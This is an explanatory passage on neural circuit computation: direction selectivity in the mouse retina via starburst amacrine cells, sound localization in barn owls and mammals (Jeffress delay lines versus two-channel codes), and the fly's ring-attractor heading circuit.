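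Spike counts supported the veto. In one test, two thin strips of light lay about 0.13° apart. Switching off one strip alone produced an average of 8.5 spikes, and switching off the other produced 5.5, for a total of 14. Switching them off in the null-direction order produced only 1.8. The opposite order produced 17.7, so the preferred sequence gave a small boost, but the suppression was much larger. When a spot moving in the null direction paused partway, the cell fired a burst as the spot set off again, presumably because the inhibition had faded during the pause.

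None of this showed which cells were responsible. Barlow and Levick provisionally suggested that horizontal cells inhibit bipolar cells on one side, and that each ganglion cell collects signals from the bipolar cells that share its preferred direction. Later researchers found that the bipolar cells' outputs are not tuned to direction, and traced the inhibition to a type of amacrine cell instead.

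### Starburst amacrine cells

A starburst amacrine cell has dendrites that spread evenly in all directions from its cell body. It has no axon. The outer third of each dendrite releases transmitter from small swellings, so the same branch both receives and sends signals. The cells release both GABA, which inhibits ganglion cells, and acetylcholine, which excites them. There are two types: On cells respond to brightening and Off cells to darkening.

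In 2002 Euler, Detwiler and Denk imaged calcium in these branches and found that each one responds more to motion from the cell body towards its tip than to motion the other way. A branch that points west, for example, prefers westward motion. Because the branches of one cell point in different directions, the cell as a whole has no preferred direction, and the unit that detects motion is the branch. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the same outward preference in macaque monkeys.

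Destroying starburst cells makes ganglion cells less selective for direction and impairs the optokinetic reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene, much as a fly turns with its surroundings. By 2010, physiologists recording from pairs of cells had also found that a ganglion cell receives stronger inhibition from starburst cells whose cell bodies lie on its null side, the side from which null-direction motion arrives.

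Such recordings did not show whether starburst cells on the null side make more synapses or stronger ones. It was also unclear whether the position of the cell body or the direction of the branch matters. The two are usually correlated, because a starburst cell to the east of a ganglion cell reaches it mostly with branches that point west.

### Filming the cells, then mapping their connections

To settle these questions, researchers needed to know both a ganglion cell's preferred direction and the synapses it receives. The shape of its dendrites doesn't reveal its preferred direction, so Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011), in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, first recorded from a piece of mouse retina and then mapped its synapses.

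They loaded the cells with a calcium dye and filmed 634 cell bodies in a square of retina 0.3 millimetres wide while bright bars moved in eight directions. They found 25 direction-selective cells that responded to both brightening and darkening. These cells' preferred directions fell into four groups, roughly 90 degrees apart.

Next they stained the tissue and placed it in an electron microscope with a cutting machine inside. The microscope scanned the face of the block, a diamond knife shaved off a layer 23 nanometres thick, and the cycle repeated. This method, serial block-face electron microscopy, avoids having to collect and align thousands of fragile slices. It is also automatic, and Denk said in the Max Planck Society's *New microscope decodes complex eye circuitry* that researchers could record the data while on holiday. After 13,000 scans, the team had a three-dimensional image of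 a block measuring 350 by 300 by 60 micrometres. They used blood vessels visible in both sets of images to find each filmed cell again.

They traced the dendrites of six of the 25 ganglion cells. The swellings on starburst branches are easy to recognise because they wrap around the dendrites they contact. The researchers picked 24 of these contacts and traced each one back to a starburst cell. They then traced most of the branches of these 24 cells and checked all 9,260 places where one came within 1.5 micrometres of a ganglion cell's dendrite. In 831 places, a swelling wrapped around the dendrite, and they counted these as synapses. In another 2,650, a thin part of the branch only touched the dendrite.

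Because the stain outlined the cells but left their insides blank, the researchers couldn't see the packets of transmitter that mark a synapse. So they also examined a second retina with a conventional stain. All 43 swellings they checked had the typical features of a synapse, and the thin contacts had none of them.

The starburst cell branches that made synapses pointed, on average, 165° away from the ganglion cell's preferred direction, where 180° would be exactly opposite. Although the angles varied widely (standard deviation 52°), the ganglion cells received 524 synapses from starburst cells on their null side and only 41 from those on their preferred side.

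Starburst cells off to one side of this axis let the team separate the position of the cell body from the direction of the branch. About 75% of the synapses from these cells were on branches that ran closer to the null direction than a straight line from the starburst cell body to the ganglion cell body. This bias disappeared when the researchers counted every place where the cells touched. A ganglion cell therefore seems to connect with some branches of a starburst cell but not with others within reach.

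### What the map explained and what it left open

A ganglion cell that prefers eastward motion receives most of its starburst synapses from branches that point west. Westward motion excites these branches strongly, so they release GABA and stop the ganglion cell from firing. Eastward motion excites them only weakly, and the ganglion cell responds to the excitation it receives from bipolar cells. This wiring identifies the cells and synapses that produce the veto. The synapses are spread across the dendritic tree, which fits Barlow and Levick's finding that small movements in most parts of the receptive field produce a directional response.

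It is less clear how a ganglion cell connects to the right branches. Cell type can't be the only guide, because branches of the same starburst cell connect with different ganglion cells. *Differential Expression Analysis Identifies Candidate Synaptogenic Molecules for Wiring Direction-Selective Circuits* (Tworig, Morrie and colleagues, 2024) showed that the lopsided connections in mice form by the tenth day after birth, and identified molecules that might guide them.

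The lopsided wiring also seems to do more than pass on the direction selectivity of the starburst branches. Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) used genetics and light stimulation to remove that selectivity from the branches in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*. The ganglion cells remained remarkably selective. Hanson and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the starburst cells' acetylcholine and GABA synapses connect, which make the relative timing of excitation and inhibition depend on the direction of motion.

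The map showed where the ganglion cell gets direction-selective inhibition. Its largest gap was that it did not show how a starburst branch becomes direction-selective when the bipolar cells that excite it are not.

### A delay built into the wiring

Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, looked for the answer in the same set of images. Some of the mouse retina's many types of bipolar cell respond later than others. They suspected that slow types contact a starburst branch near the cell body and fast types contact it further out. Motion towards the tip would then reach the slow inputs first, so the slow and fast signals would arrive together, while motion towards the cell body would reach the fast inputs first, and the signals would arrive separately.

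Testing this required far more tracing. An artificial neural network divided the images into fragments of cells. Laboratory workers and volunteers playing an online game called EyeWire then joined the fragments together. Because nobody knew the correct answer in advance, the game rewarded players for agreeing with one another. Together, the two groups reconstructed 195 Off bipolar cell axons and 79 Off starburst cells.

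The stain hid the synapses, so the researchers estimated connections from the area of contact between cells. Bipolar cells of type BC2 mostly contacted starburst branches near the cell body, while those of type BC3a contacted them farther out. Earlier imaging had found that BC2 responds 50 to 100 milliseconds later than BC3a, as the hypothesis required. If the two contact zones were 50 micrometres apart, a lag of 100 milliseconds would match motion at 0.5 millimetres per second, or about 17° per second for a mouse.

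Their model of a branch adds up the light that reaches it, weighted by position and time:

O(t) = [ ∫∫ W(x, t − t′) · I(x, t′) dx dt′ ]₊, where W(x, t) = U_s(x) · v_s(t) + U_t(x) · v_t(t)

*I* is the brightness at position *x* along the branch, and *O* is the output. U_s and U_t describe where BC2 and BC3a make contact. v_s is BC2's response over time, which is sustained, and v_t is BC3a's, which is brief and then dips below its resting level. The plus sign means any negative result becomes zero. Without this step, the output totalled over time would be the same for both directions, as with any plain sum. Outward motion produces a tall peak, while inward motion makes the dip in BC3a's response cancel some of BC2's. Setting negative values to zero turns that difference in shape into a difference in total output.

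The model includes simplified versions of both classic algorithms. If BC3a's response has no dip, the two inputs reinforce each other during preferred motion, much as in half of Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector. If BC3a's response consists only of the dip, the inputs cancel during null motion, as in Barlow and Levick's detector. The dip only reduces the excitation that a bipolar cell provides at rest, so it isn't true inhibition.

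An older hypothesis put the delay inside the dendrite, since signals that enter near the cell body take longer to reach the tip. Kim and colleagues objected that this delay alone would make the voltage at the cell body respond more strongly to inward motion, whereas recordings there also show a stronger response to outward motion. They did not rule out that the dendrite contributes, and noted that voltage-dependent channels might reconcile the older hypothesis with the recordings.

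### The On pathway and a second species

Greene, Kim and Seung (2016), in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs*, found a matching arrangement in the On pathway. They reconstructed 77 On starburst cells and 271 On bipolar cell axons. Bipolar cells of type BC7 mainly contacted starburst branches near the starburst cell body, and two subtypes of BC5 contacted them further out. Most of the evidence suggested that BC7 gives sustained responses and BC5 brief ones, although Greene and colleagues acknowledged one conflicting report. They still had to infer synapses from contact.

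In *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2016) stained another mouse retina conventionally, which let them see the synapses. Their findings weakened the case for a delay line. BC2 synapses overlapped with those of BC3a instead of lying closer to the cell body, although those of a third type, BC1, did lie closer. BC7 and BC5 were arranged as Greene and colleagues had found, but in published recordings BC7 responded briefly, whereas the hypothesis requires a sustained response. Ding and colleagues suggested that the branches may simply connect with whichever bipolar cells are present at their depth in the retina.

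Starburst cells inhibit one another through synapses whose positions differ between rabbits and mice. In rabbits, many lie near the tips of the branches, while in mice they lie in the third of each branch nearest the cell body. Eye size may explain the difference. One degree of the visual scene covers 150 micrometres of a rabbit's retina but only 30 of a mouse's, so the same movement crosses the mouse's retina at a fifth of the speed.

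Ding and colleagues simulated a starburst cell with six neighbours and varied the spacing between them to imitate each species' wiring. Direction selectivity declined below about 500 micrometres per second with rabbit-like wiring but persisted down to 100 with mouse-like wiring. Each speed corresponds to about 3.3° per second in that species. Calcium imaging confirmed that real mouse branches remain selective at 100 micrometres per second, which is good evidence that the simulation accurately represents how mouse starburst cells handle slow motion. The comparison with rabbits relies on the model and earlier recordings.

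Starburst cells can detect direction without this mutual inhibition. Oesch and Taylor (2010), in *Tetrodotoxin-Resistant Sodium Channels Contribute to Directional Responses in Starburst Amacrine Cells*, found that the cells' excitatory currents remained directional when GABA receptors were blocked. Ding and colleagues found that blocking these receptors made mouse starburst branches less direction-selective, especially for high-contrast patterns. Inhibition therefore seems to extend the range of conditions in which a branch can signal direction.

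### Testing the delay line

The space-time hypothesis depends on the signals that bipolar cells deliver, which electron microscopy cannot show. Early recordings offered little support for it. Physiologists found that BC5 and BC7 respond with similar timing, and imaging with small spots of light showed the same for most bipolar types of the same polarity. Two groups that measured currents at the starburst cell body disagreed about whether inputs near and far from it differ. The starburst network also remained direction-selective when researchers blocked all bipolar input and stimulated the network directly with light.

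Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites*, measured the transmitter glutamate that bipolar cells release onto On starburst cells in mice. They gave the starburst cells a protein that glows when it binds glutamate, and flashed a spot of light for two seconds. Near the cell body, the signal settled at 33% of its peak, compared with 16% further out. Its onset was equally fast in both places, so there was no simple time lag. The inputs near the cell body can nevertheless act like a delayed signal, because they are still releasing glutamate when a moving object reaches the outer ones.

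In a simulated branch, swapping the two kinds of input reversed the preferred direction, and making all the inputs alike weakened the selectivity. But the effect was strong only below about 0.5 millimetres per second, while real branches are selective from 0.1 to 2 millimetres per second. The difference in timing also disappeared when the researchers used a rapidly flickering random pattern. These results support a delay line as an explanation for large, slow objects, but not for motion in general.

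Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells*, reached a similar conclusion with moving bars, which activate bipolar cells differently from stationary flashes. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters a model and keeps the best versions, to find the bipolar responses that would make a starburst cell most selective. The best inputs were slow and delayed near the cell body and brief further out, much as Kim and colleagues had proposed. The responses that Gaynes and colleagues recorded in mice could also increase the model's selectivity, but not to the level of real starburst cells. A complete explanation will probably need to include the timing of the inputs, the electrical properties of the dendrite and inhibition from neighbouring cells.

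### The retina and the fly

The motion circuits of the fly and the mouse share several features, although they use different cells and transmitters.

| | Fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| First direction-selective unit | A whole T4 or T5 cell | One branch of a starburst cell |
| Slower input, which preferred motion reaches first | In T4, Mi9 cells, which release the cell from inhibition | Sustained bipolar cells, which excite the branch |
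| Faster input, which it reaches next | In T4, Mi1 and Tm3 cells, which excite the cell | Brief-response bipolar cells, which excite the branch |
| Inhibition that arrives early during null motion | In T4, Mi4 and C3 cells | Neighbouring starburst cells |
| Main effect on the next cell | Excites cells that prefer the same direction | Inhibits cells that prefer the opposite direction |

Flies and mice both process brightening and darkening separately and later combine them, flies in tangential cells and mice in On-Off ganglion cells. Both represent four main directions and use a dendrite's orientation to set its preferred direction. They both enhance responses to motion in the preferred direction and suppress responses to motion in the opposite direction.

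Kim and colleagues proposed in 2014 that T4 and T5 correspond to the branches of On and Off starburst cells. The T4 recordings described earlier show that the synapses match less closely. Glutamate excites starburst cells but inhibits T4, and T4 amplifies its signal through release from inhibition, which has no counterpart in the space-time model. T5 is a closer match because two of its zones receive excitation.

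The two animals also differ in how the next cell selects a direction. The fly's T4 and T5 axons are sorted into layers by preferred direction, so a tangential cell can collect signals for one direction by extending its dendrites into one layer. In the mouse, starburst branches with every preferred direction are mixed together in the same thin layers, so a ganglion cell has to select among them branch by branch. These branches are often only tens of nanometres apart, too close for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish a synapse from two branches that pass near each other.

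## How does a barn owl locate a sound in the dark?

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by listening for it. It can distinguish sounds about 2° apart, and Carr and MacLeod (2010), in *Microseconds Matter*, point out that humans do equally well with a much larger head. Head size matters because one of the main cues is the interaural time difference, the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other.

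A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. If the path to the right ear is 5 cm longer and sound travels at 343 metres per second, the right ear receives it 146 microseconds (millionths of a second) later. For a sound at an angle θ from straight ahead, the time difference is roughly

T = (d/c) · sin θ

where *d* is the 5 cm and *c* is the speed of sound. The formula ignores the way sound bends around the head, but it gives the right scale. Moving a sound from straight ahead to 2° off centre changes *T* by only 5 microseconds, while a single spike lasts about 200 times as long.

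Nerve cells can carry such fine timing because those near the ear tend to fire at the same point in the sound wave's cycle, which is called phase locking. A later cell must then compare the spikes from the two ears.

### Jeffress's row of detectors

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit, then hypothetical, that could make this comparison. It has a row of cells that each receive input from both ears. The axon carrying the left ear's signal enters at the left end and sends a branch to each cell in turn, and the right ear's axon does the same from the right end. A spike takes time to travel, so each axon acts as a delay line. The cells are coincidence detectors, which respond most when their two inputs arrive at the same time.

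Let the row have length *L* and let spikes travel along it at speed *v*. A cell at distance *x* from the left end receives the left ear's signal after a delay of *x*/*v* and the right ear's after (*L* − *x*)/*v*. If the sound reached the left ear earlier by a time *T*, the two signals meet where

T = (2x − L)/v, or x = (L + vT)/2

A sound from straight ahead makes the middle cell respond most. A sound from the left makes a cell further to the right respond most, because the left ear's signal starts earlier. The position of the most active cell therefore indicates the time difference between the ears. Neuroscientists call this a place code, or a labelled line, because the information lies in which cell is active.

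The distances are small enough to fit in a brain. At an illustrative speed of 4 metres per second, a spike travels about 0.6 mm in 146 microseconds, and a row of neurons that long would cover every direction from far left to far right. Moving a sound near the front by 2° would shift the most active point by about 10 micrometres, roughly the width of a small neuron's cell body.

In mathematical terms, the row calculates a cross-correlation, which measures how well two signals match when one of them is shifted in time:

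C(τ) = ∫ s_L(t − τ) · s_R(t) dt

Here s_L and s_R are the signals from the left and right ears, and τ is the extra delay that a cell's wiring adds to the left signal. If the right ear's signal matches the left's but arrives *T* later, *C* is largest for the cell with τ = *T*. Each half of Hassenstein and Reichardt's motion detector does the same calculation for a single delay, while Jeffress's row does it for many delays at once, so it can identify the time difference.

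### The owl's delay lines

Forty years after Jeffress's proposal, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi reported axonal delay lines in the barn owl's nucleus laminaris, the brainstem region where signals from the two ears converge. Even *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans*, which favours a different scheme for people, accepts that the owl has the arrangement Jeffress predicted. Recordings from the owl's cells support the anatomy by showing the spread of preferred time differences that a row of detectors needs. According to *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization*, these preferred differences, measured as fractions of a sound's cycle, spread continuously over a range.

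The real circuit is less symmetrical than Jeffress's sketch. In birds and mammals, signals from the opposite ear travel much further to reach the detectors than signals from the near ear. Carr and MacLeod report that in owls and chickens, differences in conduction speed seem to make up for the gross differences in axon length. A spike's speed depends partly on the axon's thickness and the spacing of the gaps in its insulation.

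The detectors also need to do more than add up their inputs, because a cell that only added would respond as strongly to two spikes from one ear as to one spike from each. Coincidence detectors fire less when the signals from the two ears are out of phase than when only one ear hears the sound. They receive the two ears' signals on separate dendrites, and their membranes contain potassium channels that open after a small rise in voltage and make the membrane leaky. These channels have time to open and weaken an input that builds up slowly, whereas inputs that arrive together raise the voltage quickly and are more likely to trigger a spike.

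Inhibition keeps this mechanism working at different volumes. In chicks and owls, cells in a nearby nucleus release GABA onto the detectors, which makes their excitatory inputs smaller and shorter. This acts as a volume control, so that a louder sound isn't mistaken for one with a different time difference. Grothe and Pecka (2014), in *The natural history of sound localization in mammals*, stress that the inhibition does not have to be synchronized with the sound wave.

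### From time differences to a map of space

The time difference between the ears can be ambiguous. For a pure tone of frequency *f*, the cross-correlation is proportional to cos 2π*f*(τ − *T*), which repeats once per cycle. A 5 kHz tone repeats every 200 microseconds. If it reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, cells with delays of +100 and −100 microseconds respond equally, and the owl can't tell whether the sound is on the left or the right.

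Most natural sounds, such as a rustle in dry leaves, contain many frequencies, which resolve the ambiguity. The University of St Andrews' *Auditory Localization by ITD Analysis* explains that only the correct location gets a strong signal in every frequency band. If the same rustle also contains 4 kHz and 6 kHz, all three bands have a correlation of 1 at +100 microseconds. At −100 microseconds, the 5 kHz band still has a correlation of 1, but the other two fall to 0.31, which lowers the average to 0.54. A cell that combines the bands can therefore reject the false location.

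The owl can infer little about a sound's height from the time difference, so it uses the difference in loudness between its ears. The ears open at different heights on the head, so a high-pitched sound is louder in one ear when it comes from above and louder in the other when it comes from below. A separate pathway compares the two levels. The opposite ear excites the cells in this pathway, and the ear on their own side inhibits them through the matching nucleus in the other half of the brain.

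The two pathways meet in the midbrain, where the owl has a map of space in which neighbouring cells respond to sounds from neighbouring places. *Location Coding by Opponent Neural Populations in the Auditory Cortex* lists two sites for such maps in birds, the inferior colliculus and the optic tectum. Unlike the retina, the ear has no surface that corresponds to directions in space, so the brain has to calculate this map.

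A cell that marks one place has to respond strongly only when the cues for horizontal and vertical position both fit. If each cue counts as 1 when it fits and 0 when it doesn't, their product is zero unless both fit. Their sum reaches half its maximum for any sound at the right height, whatever its horizontal position, so a cell that added the cues would need a high firing threshold to ignore such sounds. The fly's T4 cells also approximate multiplication.

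### The dispute over mammals

For decades, textbooks applied the Jeffress model to mammals as well. The main challenge came in 2001, when David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer studied guinea pigs, which have small heads like gerbils. Many of the guinea pigs' cells fired most at a time difference, called the cell's best delay, that was larger than the animal could experience. In small mammals, best delays tend to cluster around an eighth of a cycle, with the sound reaching the opposite ear first, instead of spreading evenly as they do in the owl.

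An idealised cell shows why such a cluster could be useful. Let the cell's firing rate, as a fraction of its maximum, be

r = ½[1 + cos 2πf(T − τ)]

For a gerbil, the largest natural time difference is about 130 microseconds. If a cell prefers 500 Hz and has a best delay of zero, its rate falls only from 100% to 96% of its maximum as a sound moves from straight ahead to one side. A row of such cells would barely distinguish one direction from another. If the best delay is instead an eighth of a cycle, or 250 microseconds, the peak of the cell's response curve lies outside the natural range, but the steep part lies inside it. The cell's rate then rises from 68% to 96% of its maximum as the sound moves from one side of the head to the other.

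A matching cell in the other half of the brain has the opposite preference. Subtracting one cell's firing rate from the other's gives 0.71 sin(2π*fT*), which is zero for a sound straight ahead and changes fastest there. On this account, a mammal's brain compares the overall activity of two populations, one on each side, and doesn't need to find the most active cell. Researchers call this a two-channel code or a slope code.

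The owl, by contrast, can use time differences between its ears at several kilohertz. At 5 kHz, a cell with a best delay of zero stops firing when the time difference reaches 100 microseconds, so its response peak is narrow enough to indicate a direction.

### Inhibition that keeps time

In 2002 Benedikt Grothe, McAlpine and their colleagues challenged another part of the Jeffress model, the idea that axons provide the delay. They recorded from the medial superior olive, the part of the mammalian brainstem that first compares arrival times. Its cells receive excitation from both ears and also inhibition, through the transmitter glycine, in step with the sound wave.

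Physics Today's *Inhibition in the Brain Plays a Key Role in Sound Localization* (2002) describes how the team tested the role of this inhibition in gerbils. They played tones through headphones and found 20 cells that responded strongly to time differences. One fired most when the sound reached the opposite ear 200 microseconds before the near ear. When the researchers released strychnine, which blocks glycine receptors, next to this cell, its best delay moved towards zero. The same happened in four other cells. They concluded that inhibition from the opposite ear arrives just before excitation from that ear and cancels the start of the excitation, which delays its peak.

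Five cells are a small sample, and hearing researchers disagreed about what the result meant. Tom Yin said that it threw "a monkey wrench into the Jeffress model". Shigeyuki Kuwada replied that in most other mammals, especially those with larger heads, best delays do fall within the natural range. McAlpine answered that most of those studies had not checked how best delay varied with a cell's preferred frequency. In a model by Doug Fitzpatrick and colleagues, inhibition could partly replace long delay lines and still produce a map like the one Jeffress described. Evidence for timed inhibition therefore doesn't by itself show that mammals lack a place code.

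Later experiments have complicated our understanding of inhibition's role. Grothe and Pecka, who defend its importance, acknowledge that inhibition from the opposite ear can't explain the full effect of the drugs. They think inhibition from the near ear also contributes, and say its role is still debated.

### Head size, frequency and ancestry

The two codes may suit different animals and different sounds. Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, tested a theory that predicts which arrangement of best delays would let an animal distinguish directions most accurately. The prediction depends on the sound's frequency multiplied by the largest time difference the head allows. When this product is below about 0.12, two populations with best delays outside the natural range of time differences work best. Above about 0.5, an even spread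 of best delays like Jeffress's is better. Between these values, the theory predicts arrangements that neither older model includes.

The low-frequency prediction held up in four mammals.

| Animal | Largest time difference (microseconds) | Frequencies tested | Best delays outside the natural range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | Below 1,143 Hz | 48 of 56 |
| Gerbil | 120 | Below 1,000 Hz | 28 of 34 |
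| Guinea pig | 245–330 | Below 369 Hz | 69 of 94 |
| Cat | 250–325 | Below 387 Hz | 29 of 40 |

In guinea pigs, best delays between 250 and 500 Hz included a group near zero. Between 500 and 1,000 Hz, they formed two groups inside the natural range, as the theory predicts. The evidence for those two groups is weaker because it comes from only 28 cells in one frequency band and 22 in the other. Harper and colleagues also had too few high-frequency cells from guinea pigs or cats to check whether best delays were evenly spread.

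This study did not include the barn owl, but the same arithmetic can be applied to it. With a largest time difference of 146 microseconds, the threshold for an even spread is about 3.4 kHz, which is within the range of frequencies at which owls use time differences. Delay lines would then be a good solution to the owl's particular problem.

But efficiency can't be the whole explanation, because birds have maps of time differences even for low-frequency sounds. Grothe and Pecka attribute this to ancestry. Eardrums evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and mammals, more than 200 million years ago. The ancestors of birds were mostly large animals that heard low frequencies, so time differences were their most useful cue. Early mammals were smaller than laboratory mice and heard high frequencies. Their heads produced time differences of less than 50 microseconds but large differences in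 loudness.

Mammals compare loudness in the lateral superior olive, where excitation from the near ear meets inhibition from the far ear. Grothe and Pecka argue that when some mammals grew larger and began to use low frequencies, they adapted this circuit to compare arrival times. That would explain why precisely timed inhibition is so prominent in the mammalian timing circuit and why its cells respond best to such broad ranges of direction. The fossils and anatomy are consistent with this account, but they aren't direct evidence of how a living mammal's brain reads the signals.

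Grothe and Pecka also cite evidence from human hearing. After listening to a sound from one side for a while, people hear later sounds as shifted away from that side. Two channels would produce this effect if prolonged activity weakened the more active one. But a map could produce a similar shift if its most active cells became less responsive, so the effect is consistent with both.

### Which parts of the model carry over

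Cells in the owl's nucleus laminaris and the mammalian medial superior olive both respond most when signals from the two ears arrive together. Owls and mammals both rely on this coincidence detection to encode a sound's location.

The evidence for axonal delays in mammals is stronger than the strychnine experiment suggested, though the delays don't behave quite as Jeffress imagined. A fixed delay should give a cell the same best delay at every frequency. *Neural tuning matches frequency-dependent time differences between the ears* describes a cell in a cat whose best delay was 345 microseconds at 600 Hz but 158 microseconds at 900 Hz. A possible reason, given in the title, is that natural time differences also vary with frequency.

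Sierksma and Borst (2024), in *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons mitigates their predisposition*, measured travel times directly in gerbils. They played clicks to each ear and timed the first spike in each cell. In 71 cells, the difference in travel time between the ears correlated with the cell's best delay (r = 0.71). Delays within the cell's own dendrites explained only about 30% of the variation in best delay, so most of the difference must arise earlier in the pathway.

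The average best delay shrank as the animals grew up, from 280 microseconds at 20 to 21 days old, far outside the natural range, to 40 microseconds in adults. About 65% of the adult cells had best delays within the natural range. This seems to contradict the gerbil figures in the table, but most of the adult cells for which Sierksma and Borst report a preferred frequency preferred 1,000 Hz or higher. At those frequencies, peaks are narrower and, according to the theory, a slope code is less necessary.

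Sierksma and Borst found no persuasive evidence in the literature that mammals arrange these cells in order of best delay, as owls do. Mammals have a map of auditory space in the superior colliculus, the counterpart of the owl's optic tectum, but nobody had found one in the main pathway from ear to cortex when *Location Coding by Opponent Neural Populations* appeared. In *A mammalian inferior colliculus model for sound source separation*, Leibold and Groß (2025) argue from a simulation that a labelled line could still arise one step later, in midbrain cells that combine signals from the medial and lateral superior olives. Recordings are needed to show whether real cells combine the signals this way.

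Carr and MacLeod report that barn owls seem to use the slopes of their cells' response curves as well as the peaks, so even in the owl, the most active cell may not be all that matters. Theory suggests that slopes are better for telling similar directions apart when there is little noise, and that peaks are more reliable when there is a lot.

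## How does a fly keep track of which way it is facing?

The circuits for motion and sound respond to signals arriving at the eyes or ears, but in the dark a fly must keep track of which way it is facing without any outside cue. It has to store its heading as an angle and update that angle whenever it turns. Small errors in measuring each turn add up, so it also has to correct the angle when it can see a landmark.

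Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, found this stored angle in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure near the centre of the brain. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, and filmed the calcium signals of neurons whose branches divide the doughnut into wedges. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and this patch, usually called a bump, moved around the ring as the fly turned. In darkness the bump kept following the fly's turns but slowly drifted away from the true heading. According to *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion*, the bump was about 82° wide at half its peak activity when the fly could see a single stripe.

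### How a ring of neurons can hold an angle

Theorists had already proposed a mechanism for this kind of memory to explain cells in rodents' brains that fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction. In this mechanism, called a ring attractor, neurons excite others that prefer similar headings and inhibit the rest. The stable states of the network form a circle, so a single bump of activity can rest at any angle.

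Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the theory as a rate equation, which describes how strongly each neuron is active and ignores individual spikes:

τ · dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [ J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k) ] · r_k + c

Here h_j is the total input to neuron *j*, θ_j is its preferred heading, and *N* is the number of neurons, spaced evenly around the circle. The activity r_k equals h_k when h_k is positive and is zero otherwise. τ sets how quickly the neurons respond, and *c* is a constant input to all of them. J_E is the strength of the connections that depend on the difference in preferred heading, and J_I, which is negative, is the strength of the inhibition between every pair of neurons. The input *v* is proportional to how fast the fly is turning.

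When the fly is still, *v* is zero. Suppose there is a bump centred on an angle ψ. Adding up the cosine terms gives each neuron the input

J_E · R · cos(θ_j − ψ), where R = (1/N) Σ_k r_k cos(θ_k − ψ)

*R* measures how concentrated the activity is around ψ. The input is also a bump centred on ψ, so the activity regenerates itself. The uniform inhibition grows with the total activity, which keeps the bump from growing without limit and silences the neurons far from its centre.

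A sum of cosines with the same period is always a single cosine, so the connections can't support two separate bumps. If two patches on opposite sides of the ring are active, their effects partly cancel, and only the stronger patch persists. In a ring with very many neurons, the equation holds equally well for every value of ψ, so the bump stays wherever it was left.

Turning makes *v* positive or negative. The sine term then adds excitation on one side of the bump and removes it from the other, which pushes the bump sideways. Substituting h_j = A cos(θ_j − ψ) + B into the equation and matching the sine and cosine terms gives the bump's speed:

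dψ/dt = v / (τ · J_E)

The bump's speed is proportional to *v*, so its position is a running total of the fly's turns. With τ = 0.1 seconds and J_E = 4, for instance, an input of 0.7 moves the bump at about 100° per second.

A pair of offset rings can supply the sine term. Suppose each of two extra sets of neurons copies the bump, and one set sends its copy back shifted by an angle δ in one direction while the other shifts it by δ in the opposite direction. If a turn multiplies the activity of one set by 1 + *u* and the other by 1 − *u*, and *x* stands for θ_j − ψ, the combined signal is

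(1 + u) cos(x − δ) + (1 − u) cos(x + δ) = 2 cos δ · cos x + 2u sin δ · sin x

When the fly isn't turning, the two copies only reinforce the bump where it is. During a turn they also push it.

### The cells and their offset

The activity of E-PG neurons forms the bump. These neurons receive signals in the ellipsoid body and pass them to the protocerebral bridge, a handlebar-shaped structure divided into segments called glomeruli. Each E-PG neuron connects one of 16 wedges of the ellipsoid body to one glomerulus. Half of the neurons go to the left side of the bridge and half to the right, so the single bump in the ellipsoid body appears twice in the bridge, once on each side.

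P-EN neurons carry signals the other way, from the bridge to the ellipsoid body. Each one receives input in one glomerulus but sends its output slightly to one side of the wedge that the glomerulus represents. The shift is clockwise for P-EN neurons from the left side of the bridge and anticlockwise for those from the right.

This looked like the pair of offset rings in the theory. If the fly turns left and the left-hand P-EN neurons become more active, they should excite the E-PG neurons just clockwise of the bump and shift the bump clockwise. The bump has to move against the turn, just as a compass needle turns clockwise relative to its case when the case rotates anticlockwise.

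### The experiments of 2017

Two groups tested the idea independently. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, by Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, began by testing whether P-EN neurons carry a turning signal. The cells from each side of the bridge also send a branch to one of two small structures called the noduli, which made it easy to film the left and right sets separately. In ten flies walking in darkness, the difference between the two sets followed the fly's turning speed (average correlation 0.65), while walking forwards had little effect. In electrical recordings, 12 individual cells fired faster during turns towards their own side of the brain and slower during turns the other way. Their spikes came about 120 milliseconds after the turn reached its peak speed, so the cells signal turns that have already happened and don't command them.

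The cells were also tuned to heading, which the theory requires because each set must copy the bump. Both sets fired at about half their maximum rate when the fly wasn't turning, and a turn raised one set's firing while lowering the other's. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) calculates the best pattern of input for updating the heading in a simulated ring of 25 neurons. The result closely matches two sets of shifting neurons that balance each other at rest.

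If P-EN neurons pull the bump, their own bump should run ahead of it in the ellipsoid body. Turner-Evans and colleagues filmed both cell types at once, using calcium sensors of different colours. The two bumps were about 2.5° apart during turns slower than 30° per second, and the P-EN bump led by about 21° at 150 to 180° per second. When the researchers swapped the colours, the lead at high speed was only about 7°, probably because the red and green sensors react at different speeds, so the direction of the lead is more certain than its size.

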